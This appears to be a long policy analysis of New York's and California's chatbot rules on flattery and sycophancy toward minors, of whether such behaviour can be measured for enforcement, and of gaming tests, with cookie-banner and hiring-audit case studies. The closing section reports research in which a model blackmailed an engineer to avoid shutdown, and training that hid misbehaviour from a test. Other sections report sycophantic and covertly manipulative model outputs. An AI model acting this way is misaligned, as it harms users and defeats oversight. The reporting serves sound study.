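The first version of New York's bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 9051* (2026), covered flattery only when a chatbot put it ahead of the user's safety. The bill listed several ways a chatbot might simulate companionship with a minor, including "generating outputs that prioritize flattery or sycophancy with the user over the user's safety". A chatbot that congratulated a child on skipping meals would have broken this rule, but one that overpraised a school essay would not, because the praise endangered nobody.

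The second version, the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--A* (2026), removed the comparison with safety and made flattery a separate item. The final version, *S. 9051--B* (2026), kept that item word for word.

| | First version | Second version | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery clause | Flattery or sycophancy put above the user's safety | Any "flattery or sycophancy with the user" | Same as the second |
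| Words such as "I" and "me" | Forbidden when the chatbot describes itself | Allowed | Allowed |
| Outputs framed as personal opinions | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Lawsuits by injured people | Yes, against operators and developers | No | No |
| Start | 180 days after becoming law | 180 days after becoming law | January 1, 2027 |

The legislature gave no reason in the bill texts for removing the safety comparison. Its removal broadened the clause, but the same revision also removed private lawsuits, which left fewer people able to enforce it. Legislators also dropped the ban on personal pronouns but kept the clause on personal opinions, though the state's employers had criticized both. The governor signed the bill on October 28, giving operators about nine weeks to comply, compared with almost ten months in California.

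The final law defines 14 terms, but not "flattery" or "sycophancy". It authorizes the attorney general to issue rules "as necessary to effectuate and enforce" it, but does not require any. Such rules could define sycophancy or give examples of it.

New York's law also has a catch-all clause. It covers any other design feature that simulates companionship or an interpersonal relationship, or that is deceptive to minors, but only if the attorney general has identified the feature in regulations. This is narrower than the catch-all clauses that courts interpret case by case, because a court can't extend it to features the regulations don't identify. Operators can also always read the regulation before they have to comply.

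The law applies to any generative AI system that converses in natural language and gives "ongoing, adaptive responses". It exempts customer service, internal business tools, and research or technical assistance, but the customer-service and research exemptions apply only to products that cannot respond on other topics. A general-purpose chatbot that a teenager uses for homework would therefore not be exempt. California's definition looks narrower because a companion chatbot must be capable of meeting a user's social needs, although the Assembly committee's staff thought that ChatGPT and Gemini could fit that definition.

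An operator in New York may provide the listed features only to users it has determined, by a permitted method, are not minors. Adults who have not gone through an age check therefore also get the restricted version.

The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation, along with damages, restitution and the operator's profits from the violation. The law doesn't specify how to count violations. Suppose a chatbot sent 100 children a total of 1,000 flattering replies. The maximum would be $25 million if each reply counted as a violation, $2.5 million if each child did, and $25,000 if the underlying design feature counted once. In California, one negligent violation that affected the same 100 children would cost at most $500,000.

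### Two replies to a 15-year-old

Suppose a 15-year-old pastes a history essay into a general-purpose chatbot that both laws cover. The essay has no clear argument and gets two dates wrong. The chatbot calls it brilliant, says it shows rare insight, and tells the student to hand it in.

Later the student writes that a friend, Maya, leaked a screenshot of a private conversation. The student is certain it was Maya because nobody else supposedly had the screenshot, but said earlier in the same chat that three other people had it too. Maya is innocent, but the chatbot agrees that it must have been her, since nobody else had the screenshot. Most AI researchers would call this reply sycophantic even though it contains no praise or sympathy, because the chatbot endorsed a claim it had good reason to doubt, given what the student had said earlier.

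| Wording | Praise for the weak essay | Agreement about Maya |
|---|---|---|
| California's spring drafts | Covered if it served engagement and was likely to impair the student's choices | The same, but only if a belief counts as a preference or desire |
| California's final clause | Covered | Not covered |
| New York's final clause | Covered | Covered if "sycophancy" includes agreement |

The praise would clearly have met the first requirement of California's spring drafts, because it validated something the student wanted to hear. A prosecutor would also have needed evidence that such praise served engagement and was likely to have a substantial effect on the student's decisions. The most obvious decision is whether to revise the essay, and a court might doubt that one disappointing grade is substantial. The reply about Maya fits the substantial-effect requirement better, since the student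 might end a friendship over it. But it fits the first requirement less well, because who leaked a screenshot is a matter of fact, not preference.

California's final clause makes the essay case much easier to prove. A history teacher could testify that the essay was weak, and nobody would need to study engagement or autonomy. The prosecutor also wouldn't have to prove that anyone designed the praise to create attachment or prolong use, as Washington's law requires. The word "context" still leaves room for argument. Warm praise might be proportionate for a struggling writer who has just finished a first essay, even a poor one. But it would be hard to justify, in any context, the claim that an essay with two wrong dates shows rare insight.

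The reply about Maya contains nothing that a court would ordinarily call praise. A prosecutor could argue that agreeing with people flatters their judgment, but that argument seems weak, especially since the legislature replaced an earlier definition based on "validating". The closest alternative in Adam's Law is the item on encouraging a child to cause "physical or severe emotional harm to others". That item would apply if the chatbot suggested humiliating Maya in front of the class, but agreeing that Maya was guilty does not encourage the student to do anything.

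Under New York's law, the praise for the essay is flattery in any ordinary sense. The reply about Maya would count as "sycophancy" under most AI researchers' definitions but not under dictionary definitions. The attorney general could point out that courts usually try to give each word in a statute its own meaning, so "sycophancy" should cover something that "flattery" does not. The operator could answer that legislatures often pair near-synonyms, and that courts also read neighboring words in light of each other. Because the law is about AI, the attorney general probably has the better argument, but a judge concerned about fair notice might prefer the narrower meaning.

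New York also forbids outputs framed as the chatbot's personal opinions, so the reply's phrasing could matter more than its content. If the reply had begun "I think it was Maya", the attorney general could rely on that clause without defining sycophancy. But the clause also covers a tutor's useful feedback, as the state's employers had warned. An operator could comply by training its model never to write "I think", and the student would still get the same bad advice about Maya.

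### What each side would have to prove

In California, the reply about the essay would not itself be a violation, but the prosecutor could use it as evidence that the operator failed to take reasonable measures. Suppose the operator tested its model on 1,000 weak essays before release, found that it overpraised 200 of them, retrained it, and reduced the number to 30. If the student received one of the remaining bad replies, the operator would have a good defense. The prosecutor might answer that the operator ignored complaints, or that it tested only essays by adults. If the operator had run no tests at all, a few dozen bad transcripts might be enough to prove the case.

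Under a "reasonable measures" standard, a court does not have to judge every reply, but somebody still has to decide what counts as disproportionate praise. The counts of 200 problems before retraining and 30 after both depend on how much praise the scorer thought each essay deserved, and a more lenient scorer might have found only five after retraining. The parties would therefore argue about the operator's test instead of the transcript. The operator holds most of the evidence, so a prosecutor would need its internal documents.

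The student's family would have a weaker case than the prosecutor. A low grade is neither serious emotional distress nor a loss of more than $1,000. If the student fell out with Maya and became severely depressed, that harm might qualify, but the chatbot's agreement would have caused it, and the clause does not cover agreement.

New York's attorney general could start a case with a single transcript. The state would have to show that the law covers the product, that the operator provided it without properly establishing that the user was an adult, and that the reply was flattery or sycophancy. It would not have to prove harm, carelessness or a pattern of such replies. The law has no exception for operators that took precautions, so a test showing only 30 failures in 1,000 would not excuse the reply, though it might lead a court to impose a smaller penalty.

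The operator's best response is probably that New York's law prohibits "design features", not individual outputs, and that a stray reply from a model trained to avoid flattery is not a design feature. The attorney general would point to the words "at any point", which suggest that one flattering reply is enough. If courts sided with the operator, both sides in a New York case would argue about training and test results, as they would in California. If courts sided with the attorney general, almost every general-purpose chatbot open to teenagers would break the law occasionally, and the attorney general would choose which companies to pursue. Vagueness challenges often focus on that kind of discretion.

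An operator that serves both states may prefer one policy for all minors. The simplest is to train the model never to praise them. This would satisfy California's clause and remove the clearest violations of New York's, but it goes further than California requires, since a chatbot there may tell a student that a strong paragraph is strong. The model could also still agree with a student that Maya leaked the screenshot, because praise and agreement are separate behaviors.

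## Whether these behaviors can be measured well enough to prove a breach

A case under either state's law would depend on somebody scoring a chatbot's replies. Supporters of these laws generally think trained readers or software can do this well enough for a court, while people who want lawmakers to wait doubt it. Recent research gives each side some support, because whether scoring is good enough varies greatly between behaviors and depends on what the agency has to prove.

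### Agreement between raters, and construct validity

A test that leads to penalties should give the same result whoever applies it. It should also have construct validity, meaning that it measures the concept it is meant to measure. Any two people counting a chatbot's exclamation marks would get the same total, but that total would be a poor measure of flattery because a chatbot can flatter someone without exclamation marks.

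Researchers often report agreement between raters as kappa, which allows for luck:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which the raters agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. By convention, a kappa above about 0.6 counts as substantial agreement, though the convention has no legal standing.

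Kappa can be low even when raters usually agree. Suppose two raters each label 90 percent of replies sycophantic. They would agree on 82 percent of replies by chance, so if they agree on 84 percent, kappa is only 0.11.

In *Lighting Up or Dimming Down?*, Li, Qu and Chang (2026) labeled 24 creative-writing sessions they had held with a Gemini model. By majority vote, they found sycophancy in 92 percent of the sessions, but their agreement beyond chance was low (kappa = 0.11). They attribute this partly to how few sessions were labeled non-sycophantic and partly to real disagreement about how much agreeableness was excessive. They agreed much more (kappa = 0.63) on "tone policing", in which the model softens the emotional tone of a text.

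### Praise and agreement need separate tests

California's clause covers praise but not agreement, so it matters whether a test of one is evidence about the other. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* suggests that it usually isn't. Each layer of a language model represents text as a long list of numbers. For each behavior, the researchers averaged these lists over responses that showed it and subtracted the average over responses that did not. They treated the difference as that behavior's "direction" inside the model. Their main experiments used only questions the model could answer correctly when nobody offered an opinion.

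In the largest steered model, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost identical in the early layers, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99 (1 means the same direction). By layer 25, it had fallen to 0.07. The direction for praise was clearly different from both throughout the layers.

The researchers then added each direction to the model's internal state as it wrote. Adding the direction for sycophantic agreement changed the rate of that behavior by an average of 16.6 percentage points across layers, and the rates of the other behaviors by no more than 1.0. Steering was less selective in a smaller Llama model, where adding the praise direction changed the rate of praise by 38.8 points and that of another behavior by 7.9. When the researchers removed the praise direction instead, they could still detect both kinds of agreement.

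A good score on an agreement test would therefore be weak defense evidence for an operator accused of overpraising children. However, the study used templated praise such as "You are brilliant", so its results on praise may not fully apply to subtler compliments.

### How well people agree about praise

*Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026) tested something very close to California's phrase "disproportionate to the context". It scores excess praise as max(0, P − W), where P is the praise in a reply and W is the praise the context warrants. W rises with the quality of the user's contribution and falls with the user's expected ability, so warm congratulations on a simple sum are appropriate for a five-year-old but excessive for an engineer.

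Two of the authors labeled 1,000 replies and agreed with a kappa of 0.74. They then asked two American schoolteachers, each with more than 30 years in the classroom, to label replies using only a definition of praise. The teachers' kappa was 0.58 with each other and averaged 0.45 with the authors. That is respectable for people with no shared training, but each side in a penalty case could probably find an experienced teacher to support its position.

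Software can rank replies better than it can judge them one at a time. Vennemeyer and colleagues report how often each method scored a reply with excessive praise above an acceptable one, where 50 percent is guessing. Against the teachers' labels, their formula did this 84 percent of the time. The older metrics based on preserving the user's face reached 71 percent, and GPT-5.4, which they simply asked to judge the replies, reached 70 percent. An agency that asked a capable model "is this sycophantic?" would therefore get a fairly poor detector of excessive praise.

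The formula also requires someone to grade the user's work. This is easy for economics questions with an answer key, but the human annotators found no excessive praise in GPT-5.4's replies to those questions. They found it in 50 percent of replies about moral reasoning, where people can dispute both the grade and the praise. The researchers say no value-free threshold exists and leave the standard adjustable. A state that adopted the formula would still have to decide how much encouragement a 15-year-old should get.

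When companies have similar results, their ranking can also depend on the test. In the hand-labeled replies, Claude Sonnet 4.6 overpraised slightly more often than GPT-5.4 (18.6 versus 17.0 percent). In the much larger automated test, GPT-5.4 overpraised more often (15.1 versus 12.0 percent). Neither result is wrong, because the two sets of replies differ, but a regulator could have named either company as the worse offender.

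Even so, excessive praise is one of the more promising parts of sycophancy to measure. Vennemeyer and colleagues describe a survey in which unwarranted praise was among the behaviors that experts most consistently recognized as sycophantic. The experts disagreed about many other behaviors.

### Tests of agreement

Agreement with a false claim looks easier to measure, because a computer can compare the model's answer with an answer key. But the wording of a test can greatly change the result. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026) audited SycEval, a benchmark that records whether a model changes its answer when a user objects. SycEval had found that models gave way more often when the objection came before their answer than when it came after.

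The auditors noticed that only the early objection named an alternative answer in the two mildest versions, so they wrote a late objection that also named one. Naming an answer made models follow the user 14 to 50 percentage points more often. When both objections named an answer, the effect of timing reversed in three of five comparisons.

The auditors also moved a routine instruction about answer format from the objection to the original question. On the same 36 questions, this made one model give way 19.0 points more often and another 7.8 points less often. The gap between two products could therefore shift by about 27 points because of where an inspector put one sentence. The auditors tested only small open models, and large commercial chatbots may be steadier. They scored the multiple-choice answers by exact matching, so any two inspectors would have got the same numbers from the same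 wording, but that agreement did not make the test valid.

*BASIL* (2025) points out that a user's objection may contain real evidence, in which case changing the answer is rational, not sycophantic. Yet one of the three tests that *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) runs side by side counts every opinion the model shares with the user as sycophantic, however reasonable the opinion. The test in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) first labels each user claim for whether it is valid, how much is at stake and how open the question is, so the scorer can tell appropriate agreement from deference.

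When a question has no answer key, researchers often compare models' responses with people's, as the face-preservation studies did. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) warns that a gap between the two may reflect wider differences, such as in moral judgment, rather than sycophancy. For example, a model may be more forgiving than Reddit users about trash bags left in a park because it applies more lenient moral standards.

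### A questionnaire for whole conversations

*The Social Sycophancy Scale* asks readers what they noticed in a conversation, instead of relying on answer keys or human comparisons. The researchers started with 30 statements and kept eight, which fall into three groups: uncritical agreement ("Supported A's viewpoint"), obsequiousness ("Showed excessive flattery") and excitement ("Appeared excited to engage with A"). In three studies with 877 participants in all, each person read one conversation and rated the chatbot. In the last two studies, the final items had good internal consistency (0.86 and 0.83), which means the eight ratings tend to rise and fall together, but not necessarily that two readers would give the same conversation the same score.

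The scale clearly separates extremes. In the second study, a chatbot instructed to agree and flatter averaged 4.09 out of 5, and one instructed to challenge the user averaged 2.70. Three AI models rated 838 conversations and separated the two kinds even more sharply, but each model rated each conversation only once, and the researchers left open whether the models' ratings agreed. Most commercial chatbots probably fall somewhere between these extremes.

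The total is also hard to interpret as a measure of wrongdoing, because a chatbot gains points for supporting a user who is right. It also gains points for enthusiasm, which participants associated with trust and good information, whereas they associated obsequiousness with the opposite. A prosecutor would do better to report the three groups separately.

### Manipulation and dark patterns in conversation

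*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known test of dark patterns in chatbots. It has 660 prompts in six categories, all written to provoke these patterns. The researchers gave the prompts to 14 models and had three other models judge the 9,240 replies. Human annotators also labeled 1,680 examples, so the judges can be checked against human labels.

| Category | Judges' agreement with people (kappa) | Share of replies the judges flagged |
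|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | 0.90–0.98 | 50–56% |
| Posing as human | 0.64–0.75 | 18–40% |
| Fostering friendship to retain users | 0.62–0.72 | 49–77% |
| Sycophancy | 0.27–0.73 | 4–13% |
| Changing the meaning of a user's text | 0.42–0.56 | 49–79% |
| Favoring the company's own products | 0.44–0.49 | 15–29% |

The judges agreed with people best on harmful content, which is not a dark pattern in the usual sense. One judge flagged three times as many replies for sycophancy as another, although all three judges ranked Mistral 7B as the most sycophantic model. Such judges may be good enough to identify the worst product on a list but not to decide whether a company exceeded a fixed limit. The judges date from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

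DarkBench also leaves out several practices that lawmakers have banned. Kran and colleagues excluded confirm shaming and false urgency because they thought chatbots rarely used them. Their sycophancy prompts mostly concern conspiracy theories, pseudoscience and controversial opinions, so a chatbot that overpraises every school essay could still do well on the benchmark.

Google DeepMind measured the methods and effects of manipulation separately. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants gave their view on a policy, an investment or a health supplement. They then either read one-sided information cards or talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a covert goal of influencing that view. The model's instructions were either to use manipulative tactics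 or to avoid deceiving anyone.

An automated judge checked the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to guilt, false promises and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3 percent of replies from the model version with manipulative instructions and 8.8 percent from the other. Yet the two versions did not differ significantly in how often they changed people's views on policy. Appeals to guilt and fear were associated with less change. These are only correlations, and the model may have appealed to guilt when a participant was already resisting.

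An authority enforcing the EU's ban on harmful manipulation therefore can't infer from the number of guilt trips that they distorted anyone's decision. It also can't infer manipulation from changed opinions alone, which is why Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive efficacy". Results also differed between India and the two Western countries in 22 of 24 comparisons, so evidence from one population may not hold for another.

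### What each kind of rule requires an agency to prove

These weaknesses matter more for some rules than for others.

| What the agency must prove | Typical rule | Useful evidence | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bad reply | Example-based | A transcript that independent readers label the same way | Borderline wording |
| A rate across many conversations | A numerical limit, or a duty of reasonable measures | A random sample, scored with known error rates | Getting typical conversations from the company |
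| Harm or impaired choice | Outcome-based | An experiment with a fair comparison | Tactics do not reliably predict effects |
| An inadequate test | Process-based | The company's test, records and results | No agreed standard of adequacy |

An agency may find it easiest to prove that a company's test was inadequate, because this does not require defining sycophancy. The agency could repeat the test with the formatting instruction in a different place. If the score changed sharply, the company would have to explain why it had relied on the original score.

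The agency should also make sure that the company tested the product it sells. Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026), in *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, gave 13 small models 275 characters to play and counted how often they agreed with users' opinions. One Llama model agreed 36 percent of the time as a plain assistant but averaged 5 percent in character. A Gemma model rose from 37 to 59 percent. A developer's published score for a base model may therefore reveal little about a companion app that another company builds on it.

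### Why most flagged replies may be lawful

Large chatbot services produce too many replies for people to read, so an agency would probably use an automated detector. When breaches are rare, even a good detector can be wrong about most of the replies it flags.

As an illustration, suppose that 2 percent of a chatbot's replies breach the rule. A detector catches 90 percent of the breaches and wrongly flags 5 percent of the other replies. Out of 10,000 replies:

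- 200 are breaches, and the detector flags 180 of them.
- 9,800 are lawful, and the detector flags 490 of them.
- Only 180 of the 670 flagged replies, or about 27 percent, are real breaches.

A flag alone would therefore fall well short of the usual civil standard of "more likely than not". If New York's attorney general treated every flag as a violation and sought the $25,000 maximum for each, the penalties would total $16.75 million, including $12.25 million for lawful replies.

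Real detectors can be worse than this. *PersistBench* (2026), which tests how chatbots use their memories of a user, compared its sycophancy judge with human labels on 50 replies. About 83 percent of the judge's flags were correct. The published figures imply that 31 of the 50 replies were failures and that the judge wrongly flagged 5 of the other 19. If the judge made mistakes at the same rate on a service where 2 percent of replies were failures, only about 6 percent of its flags would be correct. Nineteen replies are too few for a precise estimate, but the example shows why an accuracy figure means little without the share of breaches in the sample.

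Human review helps considerably. If reviewers in the illustration confirm 90 percent of the real breaches and wrongly confirm 5 percent of the lawful replies as breaches, they will confirm about 187 replies, of which 87 percent are real breaches. This optimistically assumes that reviewers and the detector make unrelated mistakes, when both may misjudge the same borderline reply. An agency could penalize only replies that several reviewers independently call breaches. It would miss some real breaches, but the company would have less reason to complain of unfair surprise.

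A rule that limits the rate of breaches avoids having to prove each one. If the agency knows the detector's error rates, it can correct for them:

true rate = (flagged rate − false-flag rate) / (catch rate − false-flag rate)

In the illustration, this gives a true rate of (6.7 − 5) / (90 − 5), or 2 percent. But if the detector flags 6 percent of lawful replies rather than 5, the same 6.7 percent flag rate implies a true rate of only 0.8 percent. The agency would therefore have to measure the error rates carefully, on conversations from the same product.

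It could also have people read a random sample. If they found 20 breaches in 1,000 replies, the true rate would probably be between about 1 and 3 percent. That would clear a company under a 5 percent limit but not decide a case under a 2 percent limit. Rate limits suit excessive praise, where one instance usually does little damage, but are poorly suited to false medicine doses, because a single reply can injure someone.

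A detector's flags are more reliable in stress tests that provoke many breaches. If half the replies in a test are breaches, the detector in the illustration will be right about 95 percent of the time when it flags one. An inspector who poses as a teenager saying goodbye can therefore trust each flag more, but cannot use the result to estimate how often ordinary users see the behavior.

### Which parts are measurable now

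Existing tests can detect some forms of sycophancy, such as endorsing a specific false claim or dropping a correct answer when the user offers no new evidence. Inspectors would have to vary the wording and test the finished product. Tests can also detect gross overpraise of work that other people can grade, such as the history essay with two wrong dates. Scores for mild overpraise, sympathy and taking sides in a quarrel still depend too much on the scorer to justify a penalty based on one reply.

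For manipulation, researchers can run experiments to measure average changes in belief. They can also count the tactics that a rule names, as long as they check the counts against human labels. But they can't reliably tell whether a particular user's capacity to decide was impaired, either from a transcript or from the number of tactics.

On-screen dark patterns, such as a false timer, are still the easiest of these behaviors to prove. When judging conversations, automated judges agree with people reasonably well about whether a chatbot poses as human or cultivates a friendship, but less well about whether it favors its maker's products or distorts a user's text.

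California's flattery clause is easier to support with existing tests than New York's because it covers only praise. If New York's attorney general relied on the word "sycophancy" to cover agreement with users as well as praise, the safest first cases would be those about plainly false claims.

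## Whether companies fix only what is measured

If agencies begin with the breaches that are easiest to prove, they will test for the parts of sycophancy that existing tests can detect, and companies will soon learn which parts those are. Critics of test-based rules expect companies to fix those parts and ignore the rest. Supporters reply that users are better off with one problem fixed than with none.

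The critics could be right in two ways. A company might improve its score while its chatbot stays just as sycophantic in ways the test misses, which would make the score a poor measure of sycophancy. Or the company might put less effort into reducing the sycophancy that isn't tested, which could leave users worse off than before the rule. There is good evidence that scores become less meaningful, but much less evidence that users end up worse off.

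### Goodhart's law and effort across several tasks

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once a government relies on it to control the economy. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its familiar wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Suppose a flattery test counts words like "brilliant" in a model's replies to students' weak essays. Before anyone enforces a rule based on the test, the count probably tracks flattery fairly well. Once the rule is enforced, a company can reduce the count to zero by training its model to say that a weak essay is "ready to hand in" instead, which is still wrong advice.

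Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom's *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991) shows when this kind of response makes things worse overall. It models a worker with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. If pay depends on the measured tasks, the worker shifts effort toward them. A teacher paid by pupils' test scores, for example, may spend less time on creative thinking. An employer may therefore do better to pay a fixed wage, even when some of the work can be measured well.

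The same reasoning applies to a chatbot company. Let *a* be its effort to reduce flattery, which the agency measures, and *b* its effort to reduce agreement with users' mistakes, which the agency doesn't measure. Each unit of either is worth 4 to the company, perhaps because it improves the company's reputation. The total cost is (a + b)²/2, so the company's net gain is:

4a + 4b − (a + b)²/2

Each extra unit costs more than the last, and the company stops when a + b = 4. It gains the same from any split, so we assume an even one, with a = b = 2.

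Now the agency introduces a rule under which each unit of *a* also saves the company 2 in expected fines. Work on flattery is now worth 6 per unit and work on agreement still 4, although both cost the same. The company moves all its work to flattery and stops at a = 6 and b = 0. If the agency's score is proportional to *a*, it triples. But if users' protection is √a + √b, it falls from 2.83 to 2.45, about 13 percent.

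Two assumptions produce this loss. The first is that the two tasks compete for effort, as they would if the same engineers worked on both. The second, expressed by the square roots, is that the first units of work on a problem are more valuable than later ones. Small changes to the example can reverse the result.

| Version of the example | Effort before (a, b) | Effort after (a, b) | Protection before | Protection after |
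|---|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 2, 2 | 6, 0 | 2.83 | 2.45 |
| Separate teams, so the cost is a²/2 + b²/2 | 4, 4 | 6, 4 | 4.00 | 4.45 |
| No diminishing returns, so protection is a + b | 2, 2 | 6, 0 | 4.00 | 6.00 |
| Each unit of work on flattery also does 5 percent of a unit's work on agreement | 2, 2 | 6, 0 | 2.86 | 3.00 |
| A stronger rule, worth 6 more per unit of *a* | 2, 2 | 10, 0 | 2.83 | 3.16 |

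The fourth version matters because some spillover seems likely. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* found that a model's internal directions for praise and agreement are largely separate, so the spillover may be small, but 5 percent is enough in this example. The original version also assumes that a company drops a task as soon as another offers a slightly better return. Real companies have other reasons to keep working on agreement, since customers who use a chatbot for accounting or medicine want it to correct them.

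A weaker but broader rule could protect users as well as the last version does. If the agency could measure both behaviors and made each unit of effort on either worth 1 more to the company, the company would choose a total effort of 5. If it split that effort evenly, users' protection would again be 3.16, with half the effort that the stronger rule on flattery requires. Even a fairly crude test of agreement may therefore be more useful than a harsher penalty for flattery.

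### Cookie banners after the GDPR

Cookie banners are probably the best-documented case of companies responding to a rule against dark patterns. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, requires websites to obtain freely given consent before they track visitors. Most did not comply at first. In *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues (2020) examined the banners of 680 popular websites in Britain and found that only 11.8 percent met minimal legal requirements. More than half had boxes ticked in advance. In an accompanying experiment, removing the reject button from a banner's first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points.

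Regulators and courts then ruled against particular designs. The EU's Court of Justice decided in 2019 that a pre-ticked box is not valid consent. In December 2021, France's data protection authority, CNIL, fined Google and Facebook for making it harder to reject cookies than to accept them. *Cookiescanner* (2023) puts Google's fine at €150 million.

Companies responded to both decisions. *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance* (Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues, 2026) used web archives to reconstruct the banners of 11,364 sites in 30 European countries. Among the 2,479 sites with a detected banner throughout the period, the share that offered both an accept and a reject button rose from 2.9 percent in 2018 to 30.7 percent in 2024. In France, most of the increase came after the fines. Neither CNIL's published recommendation nor the end of the grace period for following it had a similar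 effect. Across countries, though, compliance was more strongly correlated with published guidance (0.62) than with the number of enforcement cases (0.42). Regulators that publish guidance may also be more active in other ways, so this doesn't show that guidance works better than fines. Toubiana works for CNIL, which has an interest in the question.

These figures have the same limitation as a regulator's metric. Dimova and colleagues deliberately counted only violations that software can detect and that countries interpret the same way, which in practice meant a missing reject button. A site could improve on their measure while still using color and layout to push visitors toward "accept".

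Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Using Salient Object Detection to Identify Manipulative Cookie Banners that Circumvent GDPR*, looked for this on 2,579 websites in December 2024. They used a computer vision model to estimate how strongly each button draws the eye, and counted a banner as manipulative if the accept button was at least 7 percent more prominent than the others. Of the banners that complied with the GDPR, 38 percent were manipulative by this measure. An older method, which looks only for a highlighted accept button, would have counted 27 percent as manipulative.

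The study also shows how far websites dropped designs that a court or regulator had condemned. Pre-ticked boxes appeared on about half of banners in 2019, but on only 1.3 percent of the banners that EU websites showed to EU visitors in the study. About 61 percent of those same banners had both an accept and a reject button on the first page. That is double the share that Dimova and colleagues found, but the two studies sampled different sites, and the archive method misses many buttons.

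Grossman and colleagues conclude that websites comply quickly with specific rulings and exploit whatever the rulings leave open. The claim about compliance is well supported, but the claim about exploitation is harder to establish because visual steering was common before the fines. Christine Utz and colleagues, in *(Un)informed Consent* (2019), had already found that 57 percent of a sample of 1,000 European notices nudged visitors toward accepting. The two studies define steering differently, but the evidence doesn't show that websites added more of it to make up for the reject button.

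Paywalls are a better candidate for that substitution. Some sites now make visitors choose between paying and accepting tracking, which most regulators allow if the price is fair. Grossman and colleagues found such paywalls on 6.3 percent of EU websites and on none outside the EU. An earlier study of a different sample found them on 0.7 percent. Grossman and colleagues suggest that sites adopt paywalls when many visitors opt out, which would mean that a rule making rejection easy led some companies to charge visitors who reject tracking.

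Some websites also comply only for visitors regulators are most likely to represent. About 14 percent of EU sites changed their banner when the visitor appeared to be in New York. Most of those removed it, even though the GDPR applies to an EU website wherever its visitors are.

### New York City's hiring-algorithm audits

Anyone who visits a site can see its cookie banner, but under New York City's Local Law 144, a company helps decide whether anyone measures it. Since July 2023, employers in the city that use certain automated tools to screen job applicants have had to pay for a yearly independent audit and publish a summary. The audit compares how often the tool selects applicants of different races and sexes. If the tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the "impact ratio" for women is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. US employment regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning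 sign of discrimination, although the city's law sets no minimum.

For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for these audits, and the students found 18. The law covers a tool only if it replaces human judgment or "substantially assists" it, for example by counting for more than any other factor. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools meet this test. Nobody outside an employer that hasn't published an audit can tell whether it is breaking the law, uses no such tool, or has decided that its tool isn't covered.

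In the audits the students found, all but 9 of 386 impact ratios were at least 0.8. But auditors told researchers in a companion study that many tools on the market fall below that level. Several auditors also had clients that paid for an audit and never posted it. Wright and colleagues can't prove that employers hid bad results, but a company that publishes a low ratio risks a discrimination lawsuit, while the maximum penalty for failing to publish is $1,500 a day.

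A larger collection shows, however, that employers didn't publish only flattering results. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, gathered all 116 audits they could find by November 2024, and 53 percent of them reported at least one ratio below 0.8. The more serious problem was that an audit could follow the law and still reveal little about bias. In 83 percent of the audits, race or sex data was missing for some applicants, sometimes for more than the audit covered. The law lets employers pool data with others that use the same tool, so an audit might contain almost no data from the employer that posted it. Some audits used invented applicants, and at least one gave them scores from a random number generator.

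*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) attributes part of the problem to the rules, which let auditors decide what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. California's flattery clause leaves similar choices to auditors. Adam's Law requires operators that rely only on public benchmarks to justify doing so, but New York City's experience suggests that the justification is useful only if an official reads it critically.

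According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the New York City agency that enforces the law reviewed 32 companies' audits and found one problem, while the State Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17. The Comptroller's staff also made test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools, and 75 percent of the calls never reached the agency. The agency accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the agency now has a larger budget, more staff and a new research division.

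The law did change some behavior. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using automated tools for jobs in New York City but still used them elsewhere. That complies with the law, but it means nobody audits the tools the company uses on its other applicants.

### Training a model for the test

A company that wants a better sycophancy score can train its model on conversations that resemble the test. Whether this also reduces sycophancy in other conversations depends on how models generalize. Researchers can study generalization more directly than they can study a company's motives.

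*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a different kind of bad behavior. Anthropic had tested its models on fictional dilemmas and found that they sometimes acted unethically, for instance by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers wrote thousands of similar dilemmas and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the model behaved well. Its rate of misbehavior on the test fell only from 22 to 15 percent. When they used transcripts in which the model also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 percent, and to about 1 percent with nearly three times as much data.

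Training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misbehavior in a separate set of automated audits, but a regulator who saw only that test score might have closed the case. Kutasov and colleagues call this kind of training risky because it makes misbehavior harder to detect without reducing it much in general.

Another kind of training carried over much better. The researchers trained the model on conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave careful advice. These conversations gave the model no incentive to misbehave, so they were quite unlike the test. This training reduced misbehavior on the test as much as the largest set of test-like dilemmas did, using one twenty-eighth of the data, and the resulting model also did better in a broader assessment. The quality of the explanations mattered too. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude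 rewrote its answers to fit Anthropic's constitution more closely, the misbehavior rate was 19 percent instead of about 1 percent.

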